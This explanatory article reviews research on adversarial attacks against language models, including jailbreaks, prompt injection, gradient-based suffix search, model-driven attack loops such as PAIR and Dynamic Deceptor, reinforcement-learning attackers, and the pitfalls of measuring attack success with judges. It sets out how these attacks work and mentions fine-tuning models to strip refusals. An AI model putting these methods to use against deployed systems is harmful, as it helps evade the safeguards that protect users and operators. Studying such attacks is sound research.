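# Do adversarial attacks on language models keep pace as the models improve?

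## Which parts of an attack can go out of date

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input designed to make the model give an output its operator does not want. Developers study known attacks and train later models to resist them, so an attack that works today may fail on the next release. Attackers and testers therefore need to know whether they must rebuild their attacks when a better model comes out.

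Some attacks are fixed text, while others are procedures in which a second language model writes the attacking text. Some designers of these procedures expect them to become stronger as language models improve, without retraining. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) write in *From Insight to Exploit* that their attacks "evolve with the advancements in LLMs" (large language models). Whether that is right depends on which part of an attack we consider and what counts as keeping pace.

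### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. For example, a language model that filters spam might flag an advertisement for a prize draw. The sender rewrites the advertisement as a chatty note from an acquaintance, but the filter flags it again. The sender then tones down the wording that seems to give it away, checks that the note still advertises the draw, and gets the fourth version past the filter. That version is an adversarial example. Sultana and colleagues built two attacks, Static Deceptor and Dynamic Deceptor, that use language models to do this rewording.

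In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. NIST attributes prompt injection to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, much like databases that are vulnerable to SQL injection.

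Attackers also differ in what they can see. Those with white-box access have the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and can compute how any change to the input would affect the output, while those with black-box access can only send queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the model returns probabilities along with its answer or only the text. An attack that needs weights cannot run directly on a closed commercial model, even if it worked well on an open one.

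### What an attack success rate measures

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its aim. Choosing one or the other can change the score greatly even when the attack and the model stay the same. Suppose an attacker has 100 forbidden requests, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. With one attempt per request, the success rate is about 10%. If the attacker instead makes 25 independent attempts per request, and a request counts as broken when at least one of them works, the expected success rate is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^25, or about 93%.

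The average single-attempt rate is not enough to calculate the best-of-25 rate. If 80 of the 100 requests never succeed and the remaining 20 succeed half the time, the single-attempt rate is again 10%, but the best-of-25 rate is only 20%. Real results fall between these extremes. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra that succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts and in 45.0% of test cases within ten attempts. If every case had been equally easy, the second figure would have been about 87%.

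In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how misleading it can be to compare attacks that get different numbers of attempts. They re-examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 chances per request and the other had one. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the chat model Llama 2 7B and drew 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes outputs more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

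The judge, meaning the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded, is another source of error. In a worked example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it overcounts successes on the first and undercounts them on the second. Even a perfectly consistent judge needs a definition of harm, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats the differences between papers' definitions as a separate problem. A trend across several years of papers can therefore come from changes in scoring.

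### Four kinds of attack, by what the attacker must redo

Researchers usually classify attacks by technique. For the question of ageing it is more useful to ask what work a new target creates.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker keeps | What the attacker redoes for a new target | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attack | A fixed text or template | Nothing | Queries |
| Trained attacker | A model tuned to write successful attacks | Retraining, where the old skill no longer suffices | Queries |
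| Gradient-based attack | A search program | The whole search | Weights |
| Model-driven attack | Instructions for an untuned model, and a judge | A change of attacker model, then a fresh run | Queries |

**Stored attacks** take almost no effort to reuse, so benchmarks rely on them heavily, but they are also the easiest to train against. Yin and colleagues tested a standard fixed injection on seven recent models, using a benchmark of 560 cases in which the model acts as an agent with tools. The injection succeeded in 0% of cases on six of the models and 3.6% on the seventh.

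Known techniques can do better on other tests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applied eleven published types of jailbreak to eight open-weight models, and unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65%. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The benchmark's designers suggest that these models may refuse when they recognise the form of a jailbreak, whatever the request inside it. If so, a jailbreak template would stop working once models could recognise it. MLCommons keeps its attack set secret, partly so that developers cannot tune their models to it.

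**Trained attackers** still partly work against models they weren't trained on. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, to train a small open model to write prompt injections. It trained against a sequence of increasingly robust OpenAI models ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. On Muse-Spark-1.2, a Meta model absent from its training, the attacker succeeded in 35.5% of test cases within ten attempts. Further training against that model raised the figure to 82.3%. On Meta's next minor release, the retrained attacker succeeded in 73.9% of cases, about eight points lower.

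But retraining can fail if the first target is too strong or too weak. When Yin and colleagues trained an untuned model directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded, so it received no reward to learn from and its final success rate was 0%. An attacker trained first on the weaker GPT-4o-mini and then on GPT-5.6-Luna reached only 1.4% on Luna, while one that started on the more robust GPT-5-nano reached 87.5%. An attacker that has not been retrained for a few model generations may therefore need to train on intermediate targets before it works on the newest models.

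A developer can also deliberately make its own attacker out of date by training new models against it. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an internal attacker model that could break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks, and the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, now fails on 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. OpenAI plans to train stronger successors to the attacker.

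**Gradient-based attacks** on chat models go back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attack program appends a string of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) to a forbidden request *x* and tries to minimise the loss −log p(*y* | *x*, string), where *y* is an opening that signals compliance. At each step, it uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist replacements for each token, tests a random batch of them on the model, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss. According to Nasr and colleagues, the attack usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries, about 256,000 queries in all, for a 20-token string.

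The gradient and the loss both depend on a particular model's weights, so attacking a new model requires a new search. If the target's weights are private, the attacker has to search on open models and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model it was not developed against. Zou and colleagues' attacks transferred to several commercial chatbots, but their success rates varied widely. A string reused in this way is a stored attack, and can be expected to go out of date as other stored attacks do.

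**Model-driven attacks** use a language model instead of a gradient to choose what to try next. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, PAIR. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker model revises the prompt based on the whole exchange. PAIR doesn't update any weights, and any language model that accepts queries can serve as the attacker.

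Chao and colleagues compared PAIR with two of the other kinds of attack. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to the open model Vicuna, 48% to GPT-4 and none to Claude 2. The gradient search succeeded on 56% to Vicuna and could not run on the other two models. Ten popular stored templates averaged 56% on Vicuna, 3% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude 2. The comparison is somewhat tilted toward PAIR, because it had many tries at each request, while the template figures are averages over single templates.

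The attacker model can be replaced, but it is only one part of such an attack. Chao and colleagues also wrote the attacker's instructions, which set out three persuasion strategies with examples, and chose the judge and the number of rounds. These stay the same when a newer attacker model is swapped in. If targets have learned to resist a strategy that the instructions prescribe, the instructions may hold back a more capable attacker, or it may find a way around them. We can't tell which from the design alone.

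Swapping in a newer model as the attacker can also require training. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) note that safety-tuned models typically refuse to act as attackers. They first had to fine-tune 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove the refusals. This taught the models to comply and was not aimed at any particular target, so it differs from building a trained attacker. It is still an extra step beyond using the newest model, and an outsider cannot do it in the same way on a model whose weights are private.

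### Three readings of "keeps pace"

Saying that an attack keeps pace with better models can mean that the procedure still runs without retraining, that it stays equally successful as attacker and target both improve, or that it becomes more successful. These claims need quite different evidence.

An attack procedure still runs if a newer attacker model can complete the loop against a newer target. PAIR's design almost guarantees that it passes this test, but passing doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

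The other two readings concern success rates when both sides change, and here a made-up example helps. Suppose an attack produces these rates:

| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker model | 60% | 30% |
| New attacker model | 80% | 45% |

The new attacker model beats the old one on both targets, so the attack does improve as language models do. But its success rate still fell, from 60% when the attacker and target were both old models to 45% when both were new. An experiment that varies only the attacker compares figures within a column, and one that varies only the target compares figures within a row. Testing whether the attack keeps pace requires comparing the figures on the diagonal, where both models change.

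Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 combinations of attackers and targets of varying strength. Stronger attackers did better, and any fixed attacker did worse as its targets improved. Whether attacks keep pace when both sides improve therefore depends on how fast each side improves, which can't be determined from a single pairing.

Most attack papers test the models available at the time of writing. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) describes its results as a "snapshot" and places the lasting value in its method rather than in the particular prompts it found. Such results can establish that an attack works, but showing that its success stays level or rises requires testing a series of model generations with the same test cases, number of attempts and judge.

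Some series of measurements exist, but most update only the target model. *JailMeter* (2026) ran the same 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models in order of release and found lower success rates on newer models overall. OpenAI found that the success rate of one class of attack fell from about 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good measurements of how known attacks become less effective, but they don't show what a newer attacker model would have achieved.

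Two generations are too few to show a trend, because models do not become more robust at a steady rate. In the data of Panfilov and colleagues, four early Llama models were much harder to break than their general ability would predict, and later Llama releases did not keep that advantage. Comparing an early Llama with its successor would have suggested that the attack was becoming more effective, although it became less effective across the wider set of models. Weak models can also distort the trend. *JailMeter* found that some small models had low attack success rates because they could not follow the jailbreak's instructions well enough to produce anything harmful.

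Sampling error adds to this. Panfilov and colleagues scored each pair on 50 harmful requests, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10 points if the runs are independent. A 10-point drop from one release to the next could easily be chance, but similar drops at four or five releases in a row would be hard to explain by chance.

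## The two text attacks said to improve with the models that run them

In their November 2025 paper, Sultana and colleagues say that their attacks evolve with language models, and predict that better models will make the attacks "increasingly effective for testing the robustness of state-of-the-art LLMs". They also expect the attacks to become more efficient, because a more capable attacker should need fewer rounds of revision. This is the most demanding reading of "keeps pace", since it requires the attacks to succeed more often even as their targets improve.

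### Word substitution, paraphrase and fixed instructions

Older attacks on text classifiers mostly changed a few words at a time. TextFooler, from 2019, replaces the words that most influence the classifier's decision with synonyms, while TextBugger, from 2018, misspells them. Sultana and colleagues object that such attacks need output probabilities, which modern language models do not expose, and that they don't change sentence structure. Paraphrase attacks do restructure sentences, but they follow fixed grammatical rules that need continual updating. Sultana and colleagues' own attacks can reword the whole text and need only the label the target assigns.

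The older attacks still work well on some targets. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-ran TextFooler and TextBugger against Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. TextFooler succeeded on 92% of texts, five percentage points lower than in the original study, and TextBugger on 89%. But TextFooler needed an average of 429 queries per text.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks of the same kind, which change words or characters, against three modern fact-checking systems built on language models. None succeeded more than 3.9% of the time. These systems return only "true" or "false", so the attacks had to run on a stand-in classifier, with no guarantee that the altered text would also fool the real systems. They were also limited to 10 queries each.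 The low rates are therefore weak evidence of how TextFooler would do with the confidence scores and hundreds of queries it was designed to use.

In 2023, researchers began to use language models to rewrite the text. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, introduced PromptAttack, which prompts the target model to write text meant to fool it. The prompt contains one of nine fixed instructions, many of them modelled on the older attacks, such as adding typos, replacing up to two words with synonyms, or paraphrasing the sentence. A filter discards versions that differ too much from the original. The strongest variant tries all nine instructions and keeps a version that works. It succeeded on 48% of the examples that GPT-3.5 had originally classified correctly, averaged over tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

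PromptAttack does not use feedback from failed attempts. In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) showed an attacker model its earlier versions of a hateful post, along with the score a small hate-speech classifier gave each one, and let it revise the post up to 50 times. Three open models did this successfully, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 refused.

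### How one message moves through the loop

Dynamic Deceptor, the more elaborate of Sultana and colleagues' attacks, divides the work among five roles. For example, it might start with a text message advertising a limited-time free offer.

1. The target model labels the message as spam.
2. A reasoning model receives the message and the label, and explains what probably gave the message away. Here it might point to the words about a free offer and a deadline.
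3. An instructing model turns this explanation into directions for rewriting this particular message.
4. An attacking model follows the directions and writes a new version.
5. The target classifies the new version, and a similarity checker scores its closeness to the original from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds when the target's label for the new version differs from the original's correct label and the similarity score reaches a set threshold. Otherwise the reasoning model examines the new version, and the instructing model writes new directions that take the similarity score into account. The loop allows up to eight rounds of feedback. The instructing and attacking models keep their chat histories, so each round builds on the last.

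The roles differ only in their prompts, and in the main experiments one language model fills all five, including the target. GPT-4o, for instance, explains its own decision, rewrites the message, judges the similarity and then tries to detect the rewritten version.

Static Deceptor uses a single model for planning, with no separate reasoning and instructing roles. On GPT-4o it cost $0.015 per input, compared with $0.070 for Dynamic Deceptor.

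### Results on GPT-4o and Llama 3

Sultana and colleagues ran the attacks with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. They used 100 spam text messages, 300 items from a second spam dataset, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 political statements that fact-checkers had rated "Pants on Fire". Without an attack, GPT-4o recognised at least 87% of the texts in every dataset. Llama 3 did about as well except on the political statements, where it recognised 69%.

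The table gives Dynamic Deceptor's success rates on four of the datasets when each model attacked itself, at two similarity thresholds.

| Texts | GPT-4o, threshold 5 | GPT-4o, threshold 7 | Llama 3, threshold 5 | Llama 3, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73% | 69% | 88% | 80% |
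| Fake news | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

These seem to be shares of the texts the model had recognised beforehand, since 48.5% is 48 of the 99 text messages that GPT-4o flagged. Two of the GPT-4o figures rose slightly with a stricter threshold, even though it should make the attack harder. Sultana and colleagues put this down to variation between runs, so differences of two or three points mean little here.

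The two baselines did much worse on GPT-4o. PromptAttack scored near zero. CombinedAttack is a prompt injection that combines several known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its task and supplying a fake answer. It never succeeded on GPT-4o with toxic comments or either kind of spam, but it had some success on Llama 3 in all five datasets.

Sultana and colleagues also tried three defences. The first measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. With a cut-off that flagged at most 1% of clean texts, it missed at least 91% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites in every dataset. This is unsurprising, since a language model wrote the rewrites and they read naturally.

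The second defence used a language model to judge whether a text contained adversarial changes. It missed at least 95% of the rewrites and flagged 6% to 31% of unaltered texts. In the toxic-comment test with Llama 3, it flagged 31% of the unaltered comments and none of the rewritten ones. The detector may have been reacting to offensive language, which the rewriting had removed. However, after Sultana and colleagues simplified its prompt, it caught every CombinedAttack injection with no false alarms.

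In the third defence, GPT-4o paraphrased each text before the target classified it. In the GPT-4o tests, paraphrasing restored the correct label for about a quarter of the rewrites from the larger spam dataset, but for only 2% of the hate speech and 1% of the toxic comments. Models tend to soften offensive content when they paraphrase, so this defence can remove the hostility that the attack left in.

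### Whether a stronger attacker model does better

These experiments don't track the attack over time, because the two models are from the same year. But GPT-4o was generally the better classifier, recognising more of the unaltered texts than Llama 3 in three of the five datasets and fewer in one. If success rises when attacker and target both become more capable, GPT-4o attacking itself should do better than Llama 3 attacking itself. At threshold 5, GPT-4o did worse on all four datasets in the table. At threshold 7, it did worse on toxic comments and fake news, about the same on hate speech and better on text messages. These results count somewhat against the claim, but two models are too few to settle it.

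Sultana and colleagues also had GPT-4o attack Llama 3. Dynamic Deceptor succeeded on 53% of toxic comments and 61% of fake news, compared with 86% and 100% when Llama 3 attacked itself in the main experiment. The paper concludes that success depends heavily on the attacker's ability to generate text. Taken at face value, these figures are evidence against this, since the more capable attacker did worse.

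They don't isolate the attacker's strength either. The similarity checker also changed from Llama 3 to GPT-4o, with a different threshold, so GPT-4o may have rejected rewrites that Llama 3 would have accepted. A model that attacks itself may also have an advantage, because it and the target judge toxicity the same way. Sultana and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the toxic comments. GPT-4o judged its rewrites subtle enough to pass, they suggest, but Llama 3 still detected the toxicity.

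In the older PromptAttack experiments, the stronger model wrote the more effective attacks. Xu and colleagues took the texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself and tried them on the weaker Llama 2 7B. Those texts succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama 2's own. When tried on GPT-3.5, Llama 2's texts succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5's own.

Xu and colleagues also saw one way a weak attacker fails. They added five worked examples to the prompt, each with an arrow separating its parts. The examples helped GPT-3.5, but Llama 2 7B copied the arrow into its own texts, and the filter rejected many of them.

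Yet PromptAttack gives reason to be cautious about the claim. It has the target model write the attack, without any tuning, so moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o also upgraded the attacker. Its success rate still fell from 48% in Xu and colleagues' tests to nearly zero in Sultana and colleagues'. The tasks were different, and blatant spam is probably harder to disguise than an ambivalent film review, so the drop is not all due to the newer model. Sultana and colleagues blame the static instructions, which they expect to become less effective as models generalise better. That is plausible, but Dynamic Deceptor, like PAIR, has a fixed part too. It always tries to find and remove the cues that gave the text away, which may not work on a target that doesn't rely on surface cues.

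### Newer models as attackers and targets

In the original paper's transfer tests, Sultana and colleagues saved Dynamic Deceptor's successful texts and sent them to purpose-built classifiers. Between 68% and 100% succeeded, depending on the dataset and on which model had written the texts. This is good evidence that the texts fool more than one system, but it does not show how later general-purpose models would handle them.

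The closest later test is *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which uses Chinese texts and a different attack design, so it isn't a replication. Jian and colleagues collected 5,002 posts that online platforms' moderation systems had missed until users reported them, and sorted them into 229 groups with similar content. For each group, a language model proposes a rewriting strategy, applies it, and revises it based on which posts the target blocks, repeating this for twelve rounds. A rewrite counts as a success if the target lets it through and a checker model judges that the harmful intent is still recognisable.

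With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a 2025 model, as the attacker, the attack succeeded on an average of 80.3% of posts against seven leading models of 2026. The same models missed 38.4% of the posts before rewriting. The attack succeeded about 73% of the time against each of the three most robust targets, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 91% of the time on average against small open models. The attack therefore still works on targets newer than the attacker, though less well on the stronger ones.

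Jian and colleagues then kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target and changed the attacker:

| Attacker model | Success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.3% |

GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, did worst by far, mainly because it refused, wrote a harmless version or returned a warning for 79.5% of the requests. In another 8.2% of cases, the target blocked the rewrite or the rewrite lost its meaning. Excluding the 79.5%, GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 60% of requests, still below DeepSeek's 73%. But the requests it accepted may not be typical, and swapping the model changed the checker as well as the writer, as in Sultana and colleagues' experiment.

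Sultana and colleagues had proposed something like this as a remedy, suggesting that models be trained to recognise that rewording a spam message helps the spammer, and to refuse. Such training weakens the attack without making the target more robust. It also works only on attackers who have to use the newest models unmodified. Others can use an older model that complies, as Jian and colleagues did, or remove the refusals from an open model, as Panfilov and colleagues did. The attacks can therefore improve with language models only if the newer models comply or someone has altered them to do so.

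*EvoHarmBench* also partly fills the gap in the transfer tests. For each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jian and colleagues took 1,000 final rewrites developed against that model and sent them to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, compared with 72% to 77% on the original model. The rewrites therefore kept about two thirds to three quarters of their success rate when sent to another leading model.

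In a smaller experiment, disguises written by the same attacker worked less well on a more capable target. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4o to disguise maths problems as programming tasks at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, GPT-5-Nano recognised 34% of the problems as maths, while the larger GPT-5 recognised 64%. At the middle level, the figures were 64% and 98%. GPT-4o received no feedback from the target, so Dynamic Deceptor might have held up better.

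### Whether the rewritten texts keep their meaning

A rewritten message is a successful attack only if it is still spam, hateful or false, because otherwise the target is right to let it through. Sultana and colleagues inspected their results by hand and found that many hateful and toxic texts had become milder. In spam, placeholders often replaced the links and phone numbers. In fake news, the attacker sometimes added fictional scenarios, and the rewritten text still received a high similarity score.

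Some of the published examples are hard to accept as successes. In one, the original statement falsely held a congressman responsible for a federal loan guarantee to a failed company. The rewritten statement says he supported the guarantee, which is a different claim and could be true. In another, the original is a crude tweet that rates a woman's looks. The instructing model's instructions to the attacker were to remove anything hateful or offensive and make the tweet respectful. To the extent that the attacker followed them, "not hateful" was the right answer for the rewritten tweet. This may help explain why the rates for hate speech are so high.

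Spam is a more defensible case. One message was presented as a customer-service notice and gave a number to call. The rewrite was about changes to a monthly bill and gave the same number. Sultana and colleagues argue that the second message serves the spammer's purpose equally well despite its different meaning, and that similarity should be judged relative to the attacker's goal. This seems reasonable as long as the rewrite keeps the number. Where a placeholder has replaced it, they note that a real spammer could put the details back. But the restored message is a new input, and the filter might well catch it.

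Sultana and colleagues had good reasons to use a language model as the checker. They compared two sentences, one calling a project a complete success that exceeded all expectations and the other calling it a complete failure that fell short of them. BERTScore, a standard automatic similarity measure, scored the pair 0.96 out of 1, while GPT-4o scored it 1 out of 10. But the same model writes and judges the rewrite, so it may miss the same errors in both roles.

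They answer that checking errors will become rarer as language models improve, and that human oversight and careful thresholds can help in the meantime. They may well be right about the errors, but a better checker would also reject some of the rewrites that now count as successes. Using a newer model in every role would therefore tend to raise the measured success rate if the attacker writes better disguises, and to lower it if the checker becomes stricter. The prediction that progress will strengthen the attack leaves out the second effect.

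How strictly researchers enforce similarity can change which attacker looks best. Struppek and colleagues tested three attacker models with and without a limit of ten character edits per step. Without the limit, OpenChat 3.5 had a success rate of 97%, compared with 91% for Mixtral and 75% for Mistral 7B. With the limit, OpenChat fell to 45%, below Mixtral at 77% and Mistral 7B at 70%. OpenChat had been rewriting whole sentences and sometimes reversing their meaning.

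Bethany and colleagues tested an attack much like Dynamic Deceptor but with stricter checks on the rewrites. One GPT-4o agent rewrites political statements and a second revises its instructions, with at most 10 queries per statement. Each rewrite must pass two automatic similarity tests, a GPT-4o check that the core assertion is unchanged, and a fluency check. The attack succeeded on 20% to 40% of statements against the three modern fact-checking systems, well below the 60% to 71% that Dynamic Deceptor reached on fake news with GPT-4o. The fact-checking systems search for evidence, which a lone language model does not, so the stricter checks explain at most part of the difference.

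Even these checks leave room for doubt. Successful rewrites contained more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". A claim that something reportedly happened is weaker than a claim that it happened, and easier to defend as true, though Bethany and colleagues regard the change as one of style. Three people rated 200 pairs of statements to set the similarity thresholds, but nobody rated the texts that fooled the systems, a limitation Bethany and colleagues acknowledge.

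Jian and colleagues did have people rate actual attack outputs. Among 438 rewrites that had got past a target, the annotators found 84% of those the checker had accepted to be harmful, and 77% of those it had rejected. The checker therefore barely distinguished harmful rewrites from harmless ones. Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound, because the checker missed so many harmful rewrites. But the true rate is probably somewhat lower than the reported one, though still high. If 84% of the 80.3% counted as successes were real, that makes 67%, and the uncounted harmful rewrites could bring the total back to 80% only if nearly all of the remaining posts had also got past the targets.

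To test Sultana and colleagues' prediction, researchers would have to run the attack with several generations of attackers and targets but the same checker throughout. People who do not know which model wrote a text would then judge whether it keeps its meaning and still deserves its original label. Researchers would also have to count refusals separately, because otherwise a model like GPT-5.5, whose failures are mostly refusals, would seem worse at writing than it is.

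The human raters have to judge the attack's own outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model judges of harmfulness that do well on ordinary outputs can become unreliable on outputs produced under attack. More than one person also has to rate each text. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judged whether 150 attacked texts were equivalent to their originals. Their agreement with each other was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the model judge was 0.68 and 0.64, so the model agreed with each annotator about as much as the annotators agreed with each other.

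## Repeated tests of older attacks on newer models

Many published jailbreaks are older than Dynamic Deceptor, and researchers have tested some of them, unchanged, on successive model releases.

### Stored jailbreaks on successive releases

*JailMeter* covers the most releases. Its designers wrote ten harmful requests in each of six categories, such as harassment and self-harm, and disguised every request with each of 11 published methods, producing 660 attack texts. The paper describes only one set, so the researchers apparently sent the same texts to all 12 Llama and GPT models.

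PAIR, one of the 11 methods, normally revises its prompts based on the target model's responses. This test instead reused PAIR's finished prompts, as it did with the other stored attacks, so it doesn't measure how well a fresh run of PAIR would do on the newer models.

Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single family. Part of the drop may have occurred because the texts transferred poorly to models they weren't developed against. The designers had used only two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, to produce them. A recent GPT model may differ from GPT-4o-mini in many ways besides its release date.

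In a smaller experiment, *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) compared existing handwritten jailbreaks with newly generated ones on the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The handwritten jailbreaks became less successful as OpenAI updated the model. The paper's own method, which has the target model reword each harmful request from scratch, succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three versions, so an attacker could rerun it on each version without redesigning it.

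A hosted model can also change without getting a new name. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a prompt-hacking competition held that year, whose organisers collected prompts that had fooled ChatGPT and later sent them to ChatGPT again. The prompts worked poorly the second time, which the paper attributes largely to OpenAI's constant updates.

### How the judge affects the apparent decline

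*JailMeter* mainly proposes a better judge, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response completely answers the original harmful request. The judge splits the response into pieces, picks out those relevant to the request, and evaluates only those. In one example, the request was for a book promoting violence against a group of people. The target model listed steps such as drafting chapters and seeking feedback, but wrote none of the book. *JailMeter* counts this as a failed jailbreak, while a judge that only looks for refusals would count it as a success.

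The designers compared their judge with eight others on 330 responses from GPT-4o-mini, none of which contained an obvious refusal. Humans labeled 73 of the responses (22%) as real successes. The table shows how five judges scored the same responses. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakRadar are earlier jailbreak benchmarks, and Llama Guard is a safety filter that some attack papers use as a judge. The middle column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall reported in the paper.

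| Judge | Responses it counts as successes | Real successes it finds |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 92% | 99% |
| HarmBench (prompted model) | 34% | 81% |
| JailMeter | 22% | 95% |
| StrongREJECT | 8% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 0% |

A jailbreak could therefore appear to become much less effective over time simply because two papers used different judges. If the original paper used a lenient judge and a later one used *JailMeter*, the reported success rate would fall even if both had tested the same model. *JailMeter* did find much lower success rates than the original papers for some methods, particularly those that reword a request repeatedly or break it into parts. These methods can change the request so much that the target model answers a different, harmless question, and the original papers may have counted such answers as successes.

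The decline across the 12 models is a separate finding, and a change of judge can't explain it, because the researchers used the same judge for every model. The judge was a small model they had trained to imitate the full *JailMeter* procedure, and it agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. But those labels covered only GPT-4o-mini's responses. A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still overcount successes on one and undercount them on the other, as Chouldechova and colleagues' example showed.

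Updating the model inside a judge can also change the result. When *JailMeter* ran StrongREJECT's scoring instructions on GPT-5.1 instead of an older model, the judge identified none of the real successes. The paper suggests that a stronger model applies the strict criteria more strictly. A benchmark that upgrades its judge along with its targets could therefore report that a jailbreak had stopped working when it still worked.

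### Choosing again from the same collection

Average results across many known jailbreaks understate what an attacker can do with them, because the attacker needs only one that still works. In the MLCommons benchmark, for example, known jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses only modestly on average. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) instead let the attacker learn which of 70 known jailbreaks to use against each target.

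They treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The attack program begins by choosing jailbreaks at random, and after each request it becomes more likely to pick the ones that have worked well. It needs roughly one query per request, whereas trying all 70 jailbreaks on each of the 9,036 practice requests would take about 630,000 queries.

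The best version of this attack succeeded on an average of 97% of requests across 15 open-weight models. The most effective jailbreak differed between models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss models, using the learned choice of jailbreak raised the success rate by around 40% compared with using the one that did best on average across all the models. The attacker can repeat the learning stage for a new target without inventing anything new.

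The result may not carry over to closed commercial models, which Shukla and colleagues left out of the main experiment because of cost. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

Published jailbreaks may also be a poor guide to how long private ones last. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that some attackers save a good jailbreak for a more capable model, since using it now makes it easier for developers to discover. The post assumes that the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and that its value grows by one unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months. The expected value of waiting Δ months is then

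(1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h),

which is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative. The post takes τ to be about 4.3 months. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, and waiting pays whenever the half-life exceeds about three months.

This is a toy model, and nobody knows the half-life of a secret jailbreak. But it shows a bias in the tests above. Developers could study every published jailbreak, so these probably stop working sooner than secret ones.

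### How an attacker model is trained

A trained attacker model writes new text for every request, so a developer can't block it by recognising a few templates. But its skill comes from weights that were trained against particular target models.

In the reinforcement learning that Yin and colleagues used, each round of training has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a group of different injections for the same test case.
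2. The target processes each one, and a check gives it a reward of 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the attacker's weights so that injections like the successful ones become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose two of ten injections succeed. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each failure scores (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The algorithm gives extra weight to rare successes and encourages varied attempts, but if all ten injections fail, every score is zero and the program has no success to learn from.

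Other methods train the attacker on examples. *AdvPrompter* (2024) alternates between searching for prompts that work and fine-tuning the attacker to produce them directly. *AmpleGCG* (2024) trains a model on the meaningless strings that a gradient-based search produces. The trained model can write 200 strings for each of 100 requests in six minutes, whereas the original search has to start again for every string.

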